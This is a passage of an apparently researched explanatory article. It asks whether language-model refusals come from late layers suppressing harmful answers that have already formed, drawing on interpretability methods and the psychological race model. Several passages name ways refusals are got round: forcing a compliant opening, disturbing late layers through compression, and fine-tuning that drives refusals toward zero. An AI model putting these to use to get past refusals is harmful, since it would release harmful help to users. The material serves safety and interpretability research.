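# Late-layer suppression in language models: whether safety behaviour works by stopping responses already formed

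## What late suppression means in a language model

Late suppression is a hypothesis about how language models refuse requests. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, and companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse requests for harmful help. According to the hypothesis, a harmful answer is sometimes the most likely output partway through the model's computation, and the last stages make it less likely before any word appears.

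In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant model from Meta, for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The reply began "I cannot fulfill your request". The model could have produced those words in at least two ways, which the user could not tell apart from the reply. In one, the early computation identifies the request as being about burglary, everything after that works towards a refusal, and no line of a burglary guide ever becomes a likely continuation. In the other, the opening of a guide is at first the most likely continuation, much as it would be for a question about changing a lock, and only the last layers make it less likely than "I cannot". This second possibility fits the race model, a theory from psychology in which one process produces a response while another tries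 to cancel it.

If a few late layers suppress an answer that already ranks highest, then disturbing those layers, for example by compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, might release it. Someone monitoring the model could perhaps read the suppressed answer from its intermediate layers, but would then have to decide how much weight to give an answer no user saw. If the answer never forms, there is nothing to find or release, and both attackers and defenders should look at earlier layers.

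### How a model produces a word

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The vector at one token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

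Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The feed-forward part works on the current position alone. Both parts add their result to the stream instead of overwriting it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the work of a layer as

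hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the stream as it arrives at layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. Because everything is addition, a late layer can cancel what an earlier one contributed by adding its opposite.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so token i, with logit zᵢ, gets the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The model then outputs either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities.

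The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences between logits, so a token can become less likely without being suppressed. Suppose the only two possible openings are "Sure", which begins a compliant answer and has a logit of 6, and "I", which begins a refusal and has a logit of 4. "Sure" then has a probability of about 88%. A late layer that subtracts 4 from the logit of "Sure" cuts that probability to 12%, and so does a late layer that adds 4 to the logit of "I", but only the first layer suppresses "Sure". To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare "Sure" with unrelated tokens as well, because only suppression would also lower its logit relative to theirs.

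During prompt processing, the model computes a residual stream for every token of the request, and the stream at the last position yields the first token of the response. During generation, the model appends that token to the text and runs its layers again to produce the next one. Information about a harmful request can therefore build up across the request's tokens before any response exists.

### How developers train a model to refuse

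A base model has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, and it has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then usually teach it to refuse in two stages.

In the supervised stage, developers train the model on a mix of ordinary requests with answers and harmful requests with refusals. They adjust the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in the example response, given the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

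In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, developers fit a scoring model to those judgements, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Some companies now derive part of the score from a written policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero and a safe partial answer can get a substantial one. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse. A partial answer is harder to study for signs of suppression than a refusal, because it may share most of its words with the answer the model withheld.

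All these objectives score the model's text, not internal activity such as the residual stream at layer 15. A model that never forms the burglary guide can receive the same reward as one that forms it and then cancels it, so the training procedure does not determine which kind of model developers get. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to tell which it is.

### Three ways to look inside

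The logit lens applies the final unembedding step to an intermediate layer to show which next token would rank highest if the computation stopped there. It doesn't show whether later layers use that token, or what the whole answer would be. Its results can also be misleading. Belrose and colleagues found that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In a third, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the results systematically favoured some words until the very end of the network. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

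A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the property is readable at that layer, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution against inferring that the model uses it. If a probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it may be present in a form that no linear classifier can detect.

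Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Copying an activation from a run that has some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation, and an activation can pass one test but fail the other.

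Of the three methods, only patching gives causal evidence. That evidence is limited to the prompts in the experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that other components sometimes compensate for a disrupted one, which makes it look less important than it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer may cause both those activations and the refusal. If an intervention at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the experiment's conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism of refusal, or one that operates on new kinds of attack.

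### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often observe that a refusing model "still knows" the harmful answer. This can mean at least three things, only one of which is late suppression.

**There is good evidence that harmful knowledge remains in the weights.** In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a small, old model, to produce less toxic text. They concluded that the capabilities learned earlier were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they found a simple way to switch the toxic behaviour back on. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes further training of a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.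 Those benchmarks measure harmful knowledge only indirectly, but the result fits the distinction in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) between refusal training, which teaches a model to decline, and removing dangerous material from the training data, which keeps the model from learning it.

However, a model may have all the knowledge it needs to write a burglary guide stored in its weights without using any of it on a given request.

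**A harmful concept is active during the refusal.** *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests tended to cluster together at the end of the instruction whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while the clusters at the end of the prompt depended on whether it would refuse. Information about the kind of harm is also available in very early layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a linear readout at the last prompt token to tell ten categories of harm apart in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the readout scored 0.90 at the first layer and 0.94 at its best layer.

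A model that never drafts the guide would show the same pattern, because it has to recognize that the request is about burglary in order to refuse it. An active concept of harm is therefore what we would expect under the first of the two histories, and it doesn't show that the model drafted an answer.

**In late suppression, a specific harmful response is the most likely output until the last layers lower its probability.** The clearest picture of what this would look like comes from a harmless task. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. When the model obeyed, the logit lens typically showed the forbidden word gaining probability in the late layers, peaking around layer 25, and dropping before the output.

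This test is easy with a forbidden word because the researcher knows in advance which token to watch. A burglary guide has no such token. It might open with "Sure", "First" or "To", but so might an answer about baking bread. If "Sure" were the top token at layer 20 but not at layer 28, that would be evidence that an inclination to comply had formed and then been outweighed, but little evidence that a burglary guide had formed. A stronger case would need a leading token specific to the harmful answer, a check that its lead is not an artefact of the lens, and an intervention on the late layers that results in the model giving the answer.

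### Layer depth and token depth

"Late" and "shallow" can each refer to either layer depth or token depth. Layer depth is how far through the model's layers a computation happens as the model produces a single token. Token depth is how many tokens into the response a behaviour reaches.

Suppose a model with 32 layers answers the burglary request with "I cannot fulfill your request". While it computes the second word, "can" leads through layer 29 and "cannot" overtakes it at layer 30. This is a late change in layer depth. Now suppose someone forces the reply to begin with "Sure, here is a guide" and the model continues the guide. Its safety behaviour covered only the first few tokens of the response, which is a limit in token depth. Qi and colleagues call this limit shallow safety alignment. They measure it by comparing the output probabilities of a base model and its safety-trained version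 at each position in the response, without examining the intermediate layers.

How late in the layers a safety behaviour arises and how many tokens it covers can vary independently. A model's refusal might be determined by layer 5 at the first token, yet the model might still continue a harmful guide once someone else has written the opening. Its refusals would then be early in layers and shallow in tokens. Another model might lower the probability of harmful words in its last two layers at every one of 300 positions, which would be late in layers and deep in tokens. A successful attack with a forced opening is therefore no evidence for late suppression. Similarly, a reversal in the last layers at the first token doesn't show what the model would do at the fiftieth.

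Written reasoning also belongs to token depth. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues reproduce one in which OpenAI's o3 works through a request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, notes that the policy disallows it, and then refuses. The shift towards refusal takes place over many tokens, and the model runs through all its layers to produce each one.

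## The race model of stopping and what it predicts for refusals

Psychologists have studied for decades how people stop an action they have already begun to prepare. Their standard theory, the race model, predicts how often people fail to stop and which responses they make anyway. It was developed for key presses and eye movements, so applying it to refusals is an analogy. The analogy is useful because it lets researchers derive predictions from the late-suppression hypothesis and test them against other explanations of refusal.

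### The stop-signal task

In a typical stop-signal experiment, a participant presses a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow. On some trials a stop signal, such as a tone or a cross that replaces the arrow, soon follows, and the participant has to try not to press either key. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is called the stop-signal delay. People usually manage to stop when the delay is short, but usually press the key anyway when it is long. *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues, 2014) traces the method back to an experiment that Margaret Vince published in 1948.

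Researchers can time a key press but not a successful stop, because a stop produces no observable response. They therefore have to use a model to estimate the time a person needs to stop, called the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT).

People who expect a stop signal tend to wait for it, which makes the estimate unreliable. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, recommend giving stop signals on only 25% of trials and adjusting the delay during the experiment. Each successful stop lengthens the next delay, often by 50 milliseconds (ms), and each failure shortens it, until the participant fails about half the time.

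### The race model

Gordon Logan and William Cowan published the race model in 1984. In their account, the arrow starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key. If the stop process finishes first, the participant doesn't. Logan and colleagues write the probability of a response at delay d as

P(respond | d) = ∫₀^∞ g(t) · [1 − S(t − d)] dt

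where g(t) is the probability density of the go process finishing at time t, and S(t − d) is the probability that the stop process has finished by then. The integral goes through every moment at which the go process might finish and adds up the chance that the stop process is still running.

The formula becomes simpler if the stop process always takes the same time. The bracket is then 1 until the moment d + SSRT and 0 afterwards, which leaves

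P(respond | d) = ∫₀^(d + SSRT) g(t) dt

This is the share of go responses fast enough to finish before the stop process does.

Suppose a participant's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and the SSRT is 200 ms. With a delay of 250 ms, the stop process finishes at 450 ms, half a standard deviation below the mean. About 31% of go responses are faster than that, so the participant fails to stop on about 31% of stop trials. With a delay of 350 ms, the stop process finishes at 550 ms, and failures rise to about 69%.

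A researcher can estimate the SSRT from the participant's go times and rate of failed stops. Say the participant completes 1,000 trials without a stop signal and fails to stop on 31% of stop trials at the 250 ms delay. The researcher sorts the go times from fastest to slowest and looks up the 310th, which is about 450 ms. Subtracting the delay gives an SSRT of about 200 ms. At the 350 ms delay, the participant fails to stop on 69% of stop trials. The 690th go time is about 550 ms, which again gives an SSRT of about 200 ms.

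The model also predicts that key presses on failed stop trials should be faster on average than ordinary ones, because only fast go responses can finish before the stop process. In the example, they average about 386 ms at the shorter delay and 449 ms at the longer one, compared with 500 ms when there is no stop signal. Osman, Kornblum and Meyer (1986), in *The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time*, describe the resulting pattern as a fan, in which the fastest responses are equally fast at every delay and the distributions spread apart among the slower ones.

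Osman and colleagues also placed the end of the race somewhat before the movement. They distinguished controlled processes, which can run without leading to a movement, from ballistic processes, which must lead to one once they start. The boundary between them is the point of no return. In their experiments, repeating the same pairing of stimulus and response appeared to affect the ballistic processes, while the physical form and meaning of the stimulus did not.

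### When going and stopping affect each other

Logan and Cowan's model assumes two kinds of independence. Context independence means that the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal appears. Researchers need this assumption to infer from ordinary trials what the go process was doing on stop trials. Stochastic independence means that on any one trial, the duration of the go process does not help predict the duration of the stop process. If a participant's attention sometimes drifts and slows both processes, stochastic independence is violated, but context independence could still hold.

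The usual test of the race model's assumptions compares the speed of failed stops with that of ordinary responses. If failed stops are slower on average, at least one assumption is wrong, and Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating an SSRT.

Most simple stop-signal experiments pass this test, but Gulberti, Arndt and Colonius (2014), in *Stopping eyes and hands*, trained six people over many sessions and found violations for eye movements in all six. Eye movements made despite an early stop signal were slower and smaller than those made without one, so the signal had apparently changed responses that it failed to prevent.

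In *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) discuss a survey of 14 experimental studies in which Bissett and co-workers found serious violations of this kind, mainly at delays under 200 ms. Bissett's group concluded that context independence had failed. Colonius and colleagues showed mathematically that a correlation between the two processes could produce the same pattern even if context independence held, and that the two explanations are hard to distinguish using the usual data.

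A flaw in a large American study of child development shows how much this can matter. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (Bissett, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) examined stop-signal results from 8,464 children. In the study's task, the stop signal replaced the arrow, so the children saw the arrow for an average of 569 ms on ordinary trials but only 228 ms on stop trials. When they failed to stop, they chose the correct direction 79% of the time, compared with 90% on ordinary trials. The stop trials had therefore changed the go process. Bissett and colleagues simulated three ways this could have happened and found that ignoring the change would make the average SSRT anywhere from 61 ms too short to 75 ms too long.

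Experiments on refusal face the same difficulty. A researcher might compare a request for burglary instructions with a question about changing a lock to isolate the effect of a reason to stop. But the two requests also call for different answers, so the model's go process differs too.

Independence also depends on how hard it is to tell whether to stop. When Logan and colleagues gave participants two, four or six possible go responses, having more options slowed the go process but did not affect the stop process. However, the stop signal in that experiment always meant the same thing. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (Verbruggen and Logan, 2015) tested 192 people on a task in which some signals meant they should stop and switch to another response, while others meant nothing. Going and stopping then interfered with each other strongly, especially for participants whose signals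 kept changing meaning. Verbruggen and Logan propose that deciding whether to stop draws on the same limited capacity as the go task.

Refusing resembles this selective task more than the simple one, because no single signal always means "refuse". The model has to distinguish a burglar's question about locks from a locksmith's, and the information it needs to do that overlaps heavily with the information it would need to answer.

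### How interacting neurons can look like a race

Recordings from monkeys show a response forming and then being stopped. Schall (2013), in *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, reviews experiments in which monkeys had to cancel a planned eye movement. After a target appears, the firing rate of certain movement neurons rises, and the eyes move when it reaches a threshold. When a monkey stops successfully, the firing rate still starts to rise but drops before reaching the threshold. The drop begins just before the SSRT elapses. Neurons that hold the gaze in place become more active at about the same time.

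A defender of late suppression would like to have this kind of evidence. The researchers could see the unwanted response in the neurons that produce it and watch it weaken before the movement began. This evidence also posed a problem for the independent race model, because these neurons influence one another. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, asked how a network of interacting units could behave like an independent race.

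Their answer, the interactive race model, has one go unit and one stop unit. According to Schall, it matched both the monkeys' behaviour and their neural activity only when the stop unit inhibited the go unit late and strongly. The stop process has no effect on the go process for most of its duration, then interrupts it abruptly. In this model, the SSRT is mostly the time before the interruption, when the brain is detecting the stop signal.

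The same recordings are also compatible with a mechanism in which the stop process blocks the input that makes the go unit's activity grow, instead of pushing that activity down. Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues proposed models of this kind in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*. Verbruggen and Logan (2017), in *Control in Response Inhibition*, report that this version fitted the behaviour better. The interactive model needed such strong inhibition that its go unit's activity fell more steeply than that of the real neurons. Verbruggen and Logan still regard both mechanisms as possible.

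It is also unclear how much of the drop reflects stopping. A flash briefly interrupts people's eye movements even when they have been told to ignore it. In *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain*, Bompas, Campbell and Sumner (2020) used the same stimuli in trials where people had to stop at a signal and trials where they had to ignore it. They concluded that this automatic interruption accounts for a large part of stopping when the signal is visual, and that deliberate inhibition comes later and builds on it. Similarly, a drop in the late layers of a refusing model means little without a comparison with harmless prompts, because those layers might lower the leading token on many of those too.

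### Cancelling, withholding and preparing

Someone can avoid pressing a key without cancelling anything. In a go/no-go task, a participant presses a key for the letter O and does nothing for the letter X, so when an X appears there may be no key press under way to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues note that stopping may also involve partly different brain mechanisms when the go and stop signals arrive together.

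An ordinary refusal is closer to this case than to the stop-signal task with a delay. The model processes the whole request before it produces its first token, so if the request plainly says "break into a house", the reason to refuse is available from the beginning. Late suppression would require an answer to form anyway, for instance because the layers that prepare answers come before the layers that act on the harm.

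The stop process can also fail to start, which researchers call a trigger failure. According to the race model, people should almost always stop when the delay is zero, yet they sometimes respond. Trigger failures inflate the SSRT estimate, because the standard method assumes that the stop process started and lost the race. In the earlier example, suppose the stop process fails to start on 10% of stop signals. At the 250 ms delay, failures to stop rise from 31% to about 38%, and the method gives an SSRT of about 219 ms, although the true value is still 200 ms.

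Failed refusals could have the same two causes. If someone disguises a harmful request and the model doesn't detect the harm, the stop process is never triggered. If the model detects the harm but complies anyway, stopping was too weak or too late, and only this kind of failure is relevant to late suppression. The harmful reply may look the same in both cases, but a developer would address the first by improving recognition and the second by strengthening the effect of recognition on the output.

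People also prepare to stop when they know that stop signals may come, responding more slowly and cautiously even on trials without one. With enough preparation, stopping can become something like a reflex. Verbruggen and Logan's 2017 review describes experiments in which irrelevant stimuli triggered stopping, but only when participants had instructions to stop occasionally. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, could similarly make a refusal more likely before the user has asked anything.

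Stopping can become automatic through practice too. After people had repeatedly stopped in response to a particular stimulus, they were slower to respond to it even when the rule was reversed and it required a response. Verbruggen and Logan explain that people learn to associate the stimulus with stopping, so seeing it retrieves stopping from memory. Training a model on thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals seems closer to this than to teaching it to cancel answers. It could teach the model to go directly from certain kinds of request to "I cannot", without first forming an answer.

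### Does stopping need an inhibitor?

A response can weaken without being inhibited. In *In Opposition to Inhibition*, MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues (2003) argued that psychologists had too often inferred suppression from a drop in performance. One of their main examples is negative priming. A participant sees a red word and a white word, reads out the red one and ignores the white one. If the participant has to read out the ignored word on the next trial, they are slightly slower than with an unrelated word.

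The standard explanation was that ignoring the word had pushed its activation below normal. MacLeod and colleagues proposed instead that seeing the word again brings back the memory of having ignored it. On this account, the delay comes from resolving the conflict between that memory and the current task, not from suppression of the word.

MacLeod and colleagues made a related argument about ageing. Older people are more easily distracted by irrelevant text, which other researchers had attributed to weaker inhibition. MacLeod and colleagues thought it more likely that older people do less to enhance the relevant text. The same ambiguity arises when "I" ends up with a higher score than "Sure" in a language model, since a layer may have lowered the score for "Sure" or raised the score for "I".

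Some psychologists continued to defend the inhibition account. MacLeod and colleagues themselves quote Steven Tipper, who regards negative priming as a way to observe a normal inhibitory process in selective attention. *Essays on the Concept of Inhibition* (Anderson, Buzsáki and colleagues, 2006) includes both MacLeod's essay "Cognitive Inhibition: Elusive or Illusion?" and one by Robert Bjork on inhibition as an "essential and contentious" concept in memory.

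For movements, the drop in firing rate that Schall describes is a more direct reply. MacLeod and colleagues accepted that people can plan a movement and then cancel it, and they limited their criticism of inhibition to attention, memory and other cognitive processes. Choosing the first word of a reply doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is the last step before an output, like a movement, but it is also like remembering, because the model chooses between candidates it has retrieved from what it learned.

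Another alternative, described in *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* (Ma and Yu, 2016), replaces the two separate processes with a single decision about whether and when to respond. A person keeps updating this decision using information about both the go stimulus and the stop signal. When Ma and Yu made the go stimulus harder to identify, stopping also changed, which is difficult to reconcile with two fully independent processes.

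### Applying the race to layers and tokens

The race model could apply to a language model's computation of one token or to its whole response. The table below gives a possible correspondence for each. These correspondences are an interpretation, since the psychologists who built the race model were writing about people and animals.

| In the race model | Layers within one token | Tokens within a response |
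|---|---|---|
| Go process | The logit of a harmful opening rises | A harmful answer continues |
| Stop process | Layers add output that lowers that logit | A switch to refusal becomes more likely |
| Stop-signal delay | Layers between the start of the rise and the first signal of harm | Tokens written before the harm becomes clear |
| SSRT | Layers between the signal of harm and the fall | Tokens between the harm becoming clear and the refusal |
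| Point of no return | The choice of a token after the last layer | Each token already written, though the next can still change course |

A hypothetical model with 32 layers is answering the burglary request. "Sure" starts to become more likely as the first word at layer 14. A signal of harm appears at layer 18 and takes eight layers to suppress it. By layer 26, "Sure" is no longer the most likely first word, and the model refuses. If the signal appeared only at layer 28, too few layers would remain for it to take effect, and the model would begin its reply with "Sure".

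At the scale of a whole response, the closest human comparison is someone breaking off mid-sentence. Osman and colleagues mention that researchers had already used stop-signal methods to study typing and speech. More recently, *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions* extended the approach to complex sequences of movements.

A model has many opportunities to stop during a response. If it had a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at every token, the chance that it would still be giving the harmful answer after 50 tokens would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of switching probably changes over the response, because each harmful sentence gives the model more evidence that the text is harmful but also makes another harmful sentence the natural continuation. The shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured suggests that the second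 effect is often stronger after the first few tokens.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that a standard language model runs every layer before choosing each token, so a response gains nothing by taking the lead early. When a person's go process reaches its threshold early, the key press happens early, and a later stop signal can't undo it. In a 32-layer model, "Sure" might take the lead at layer 14, but the model still chooses a token only after layer 32.

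A sum describes this better than a race does. Let D be the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "I", and let cₗ be the amount that layer l adds to this difference. Leaving aside any rescaling of the stream,

D = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₂

and if these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Sure" is 1 / (1 + exp(−D)). In the example used earlier to define suppression, D was 2 until a late layer contributed −4, whether by lowering "Sure" or by raising "I".

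The order of the layers' contributions matters only because each contribution depends on what earlier layers have written. If the contributions were fixed, the model would refuse just as reliably with the −4 at the beginning. A signal of harm that appears late is at a disadvantage because few layers remain that can react to it.

The shared residual stream also makes independence implausible. Later layers involved in stopping can read whatever the go process writes, and later layers involved in going can read whatever the stop process writes. A signal of harm may therefore change how the remaining layers build the answer as soon as it appears in the stream. Boucher and colleagues showed that interacting processes can still look independent if the interaction is late, brief and strong. A model could work that way, but researchers would have to demonstrate it.

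Variation also comes from a different source in language models. A person who sees the same arrow many times responds at a slightly different speed each time, and the race model describes the distribution of those speeds. A language model given the same prompt computes essentially the same logits each time, and chance normally enters only when the software samples a token. To get a distribution of outcomes from the layers themselves, researchers have to vary the prompt, which changes more than the strength of the go process.

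Finally, a person can stop by doing nothing, whereas a language model always has to produce a token, even if it is only the one that ends the response. A refusal therefore resembles tasks in which participants stop one response and make another. Verbruggen and Logan report that people in such tasks seem to cancel the original response before making the new one. In a language model, cancelling and replacing can happen in one step, because raising the logit of "I" automatically makes "Sure" less likely.

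A refusal is therefore better described as competition between logits than as a race between processes. Suppression is still identified by a fall in a token's logit relative to the logits of unrelated tokens.

Rescaling can also cause that fall, because many current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before unembedding. If later layers double the length of the stream by adding material that favours no token, a lead of 4 that "Sure" held over unrelated tokens shrinks to 2 after rescaling, although no layer has written anything against it. Rescaling can shrink a lead but can't reverse it, so a full reversal is better evidence of suppression than a decline.

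Under blocked input, the middle layers would instead stop adding support for "Sure". Its logit would then level off rather than fall, apart from the effect of rescaling, because nothing in the residual stream decays by itself.

### Four predictions of late suppression

**A token from the harmful answer should rank first at some intermediate layer, and later layers should then lower its rank.** In the monkey recordings, the activity of movement neurons on successful stop trials at first rose just as it did on ordinary trials. The equivalent in a language model would be a harmful request whose trajectory matches that of a similar harmless request that the model answers, until the two separate in the late layers.

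**Stronger defaults cause more failures.** In the race model, a faster go process finishes before the stop process more often. If the participant in the earlier example responded in 450 ms on average instead of 500, failures at the 250 ms delay would rise from 31% to 50%. Summing logits gives the same prediction. If "Sure" enters the late layers with a lead of 2, a contribution of −4 lowers its probability to 12%, but if the lead is 5, the same contribution lowers it only to 73%.

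The prediction that stronger default responses are harder to stop assumes that suppression has a fixed strength. Late layers can detect how strong the default is, so they might apply more suppression to a stronger one, and the failure rate would then stay flat. The prediction is also hard to test cleanly if the instruction not to respond mentions the response, because naming the response may strengthen it. Psychologists describe a somewhat similar effect in people, called ironic rebound, in which a thought that someone tries to suppress can come back more insistently.

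**Weakening the late layers should restore the unwanted response.** If the last layers are suppressing a burglary guide, reducing their contribution should make the model write it. Garbled text would only show that the model needs those layers to write coherently. A short "Sure" followed by another refusal would show that the model had tended towards complying, but not that it had already formed an answer.

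The experiment needs two controls. Weakening some middle layers by the same amount would test whether the late ones have a special role. Weakening the late layers on harmless prompts would help show whether the model becomes erratic in general, which might make it comply more often by accident.

**Later cues stop the response less often.** The later a signal of harm arrives, the fewer layers can act on it. To test this within a single token, a researcher could use activation patching to insert the signal at layer 10, 20 or 30 and measure how often the model refuses. A failure at layer 30 may only mean that the inserted signal was in a form that layer couldn't use.

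The same experiment is easier to run on a whole response. The experimenter could reveal the harmful purpose of a request only after the model has written 5, 20 or 100 tokens. A decline in refusals with longer delays would give little support to late suppression, because any model that has learned to continue text consistently would be less likely to change course after 100 tokens than after 5, whatever its late layers do.

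### Three rival explanations

**Early diversion** is the first of the burglary refusal's two histories, the one in which the harmful answer never leads. It resembles a go/no-go trial in which a person sees the letter X and never starts to press the key.

If the **decision occurs during prompt processing**, the outcome is largely settled while the model processes the words of the request, before it reaches the position that produces the first response token. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests already cluster together at the end of the user's instruction, which is compatible with this.

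A decision of this kind can look like late suppression. At each layer, attention reads what the previous layer left at earlier positions. If the decision to refuse forms at layer 20 on the last word of the request, it can't reach the final position of the prompt before layer 21. A researcher who looked only at that final position might see "Sure" leading through layer 20 and losing its lead afterwards. The reversal would be real, but it would happen because a decision made a few tokens earlier had just reached the final position. Patching the activations at those earlier tokens would reveal where the decision was made.

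With **competition but no inhibitor**, the compliant and refusing openings both gain support, but the refusal gains more. The compliant opening may well lead for a while, and it loses only because the refusal overtakes it, since no layer suppresses it. This is the closest equivalent to MacLeod and colleagues' view of human memory and attention.

| Account | Harmful opening at intermediate layers | Stronger default | Weaker late layers | Later signal of harm |
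|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late suppression | Leads, then its own logit falls | More failures | Harmful answer returns | Stops less often |
| Early diversion | Doesn't lead | Little change if the model still recognizes the harm | Refusal persists or text degrades | Little effect after the early layers |
| Decision in prompt processing | Need not lead | Little change if the model still recognizes the harm | Refusal persists or text degrades | Little effect once the response has begun |
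| Competition without an inhibitor | May lead, but its own logit doesn't fall | More failures | Harmful answer may return | Stops less often |

In the table's test of weaker late layers, the researcher weakens them only at the positions that produce the response, because weakening them throughout the prompt could also disturb an earlier decision.

As the table shows, tests with stronger defaults and later signals can provide evidence against early diversion and against a decision in prompt processing, but they can't distinguish late suppression from competition. Weakening the late layers can't distinguish them either, because if those layers contain the extra support for "I", removing it would let "Sure" win, just as removing a force against "Sure" would.

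A more selective intervention can distinguish suppression from competition. A researcher could remove only the part of the late layers' output that lowers "Sure" relative to unrelated tokens, and in another run remove only the part that raises "I". If only the first change releases the harmful answer, the refusal results from suppression, and if only the second does, it results from competition.

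For someone attacking or protecting a model, whether an answer was actively opposed or merely overtaken may matter less than where the outcome is settled, since disturbing the late layers could release the answer in either case. The distinction matters more for monitoring, because if some layer actively opposes an answer, a monitor can infer that the model has processed it as something to avoid. An answer that was merely overtaken might be one of several openings the model would produce for almost any request.

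The four accounts could each explain different refusals. A model might divert a blunt request for burglary instructions in its early layers but catch a disguised one only in its last layers. An average over many prompts would then describe neither process.

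## Experiments that forbid a model to say a word

Research on ironic rebound, in which people think about something more after trying to suppress it, began with *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987). Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. They kept thinking of it. When later asked to think about it, they did so more than people who had been asked to think about it from the start. Wegner explained rebound with two processes, an effortful search for other things to think about and an effortless check for the unwanted thought, which keeps that thought accessible. The evidence for rebound is now weaker than it once seemed. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025), Niczyporuk concludes that people usually have fewer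 unwanted thoughts while suppressing them, except when another task occupies them. In the most recent meta-analysis that Niczyporuk discusses, rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for small-study bias.

Researchers have since given language models similar instructions. They measure the effect while the word is still banned, so the experiments test whether suppression works at the time, not whether the word comes back afterwards.

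### Stronger defaults lead to more failures

Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the most detailed of these. It used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as unfinished idioms, factual questions and surreal invented sentences. Another language model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept the prompt only if that answer matched. Qwen received each prompt twice, once with an instruction to answer in one English word and once with the same instruction plus a ban on the obvious answer. With the ban in place, Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total, and also recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token.

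The default pull towards a word, P₀, is the probability that the model's answer begins with that word when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v | prompt) · P(end | prompt, v)

The sum covers different spellings v of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a leading space. P(v | prompt) is the product of the probabilities of the spelling's tokens. P(end | prompt, v) is the probability that the word ends after v, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris".

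A logistic curve fitted to all 40,000 samples gives the chance that the model says the forbidden word anyway:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

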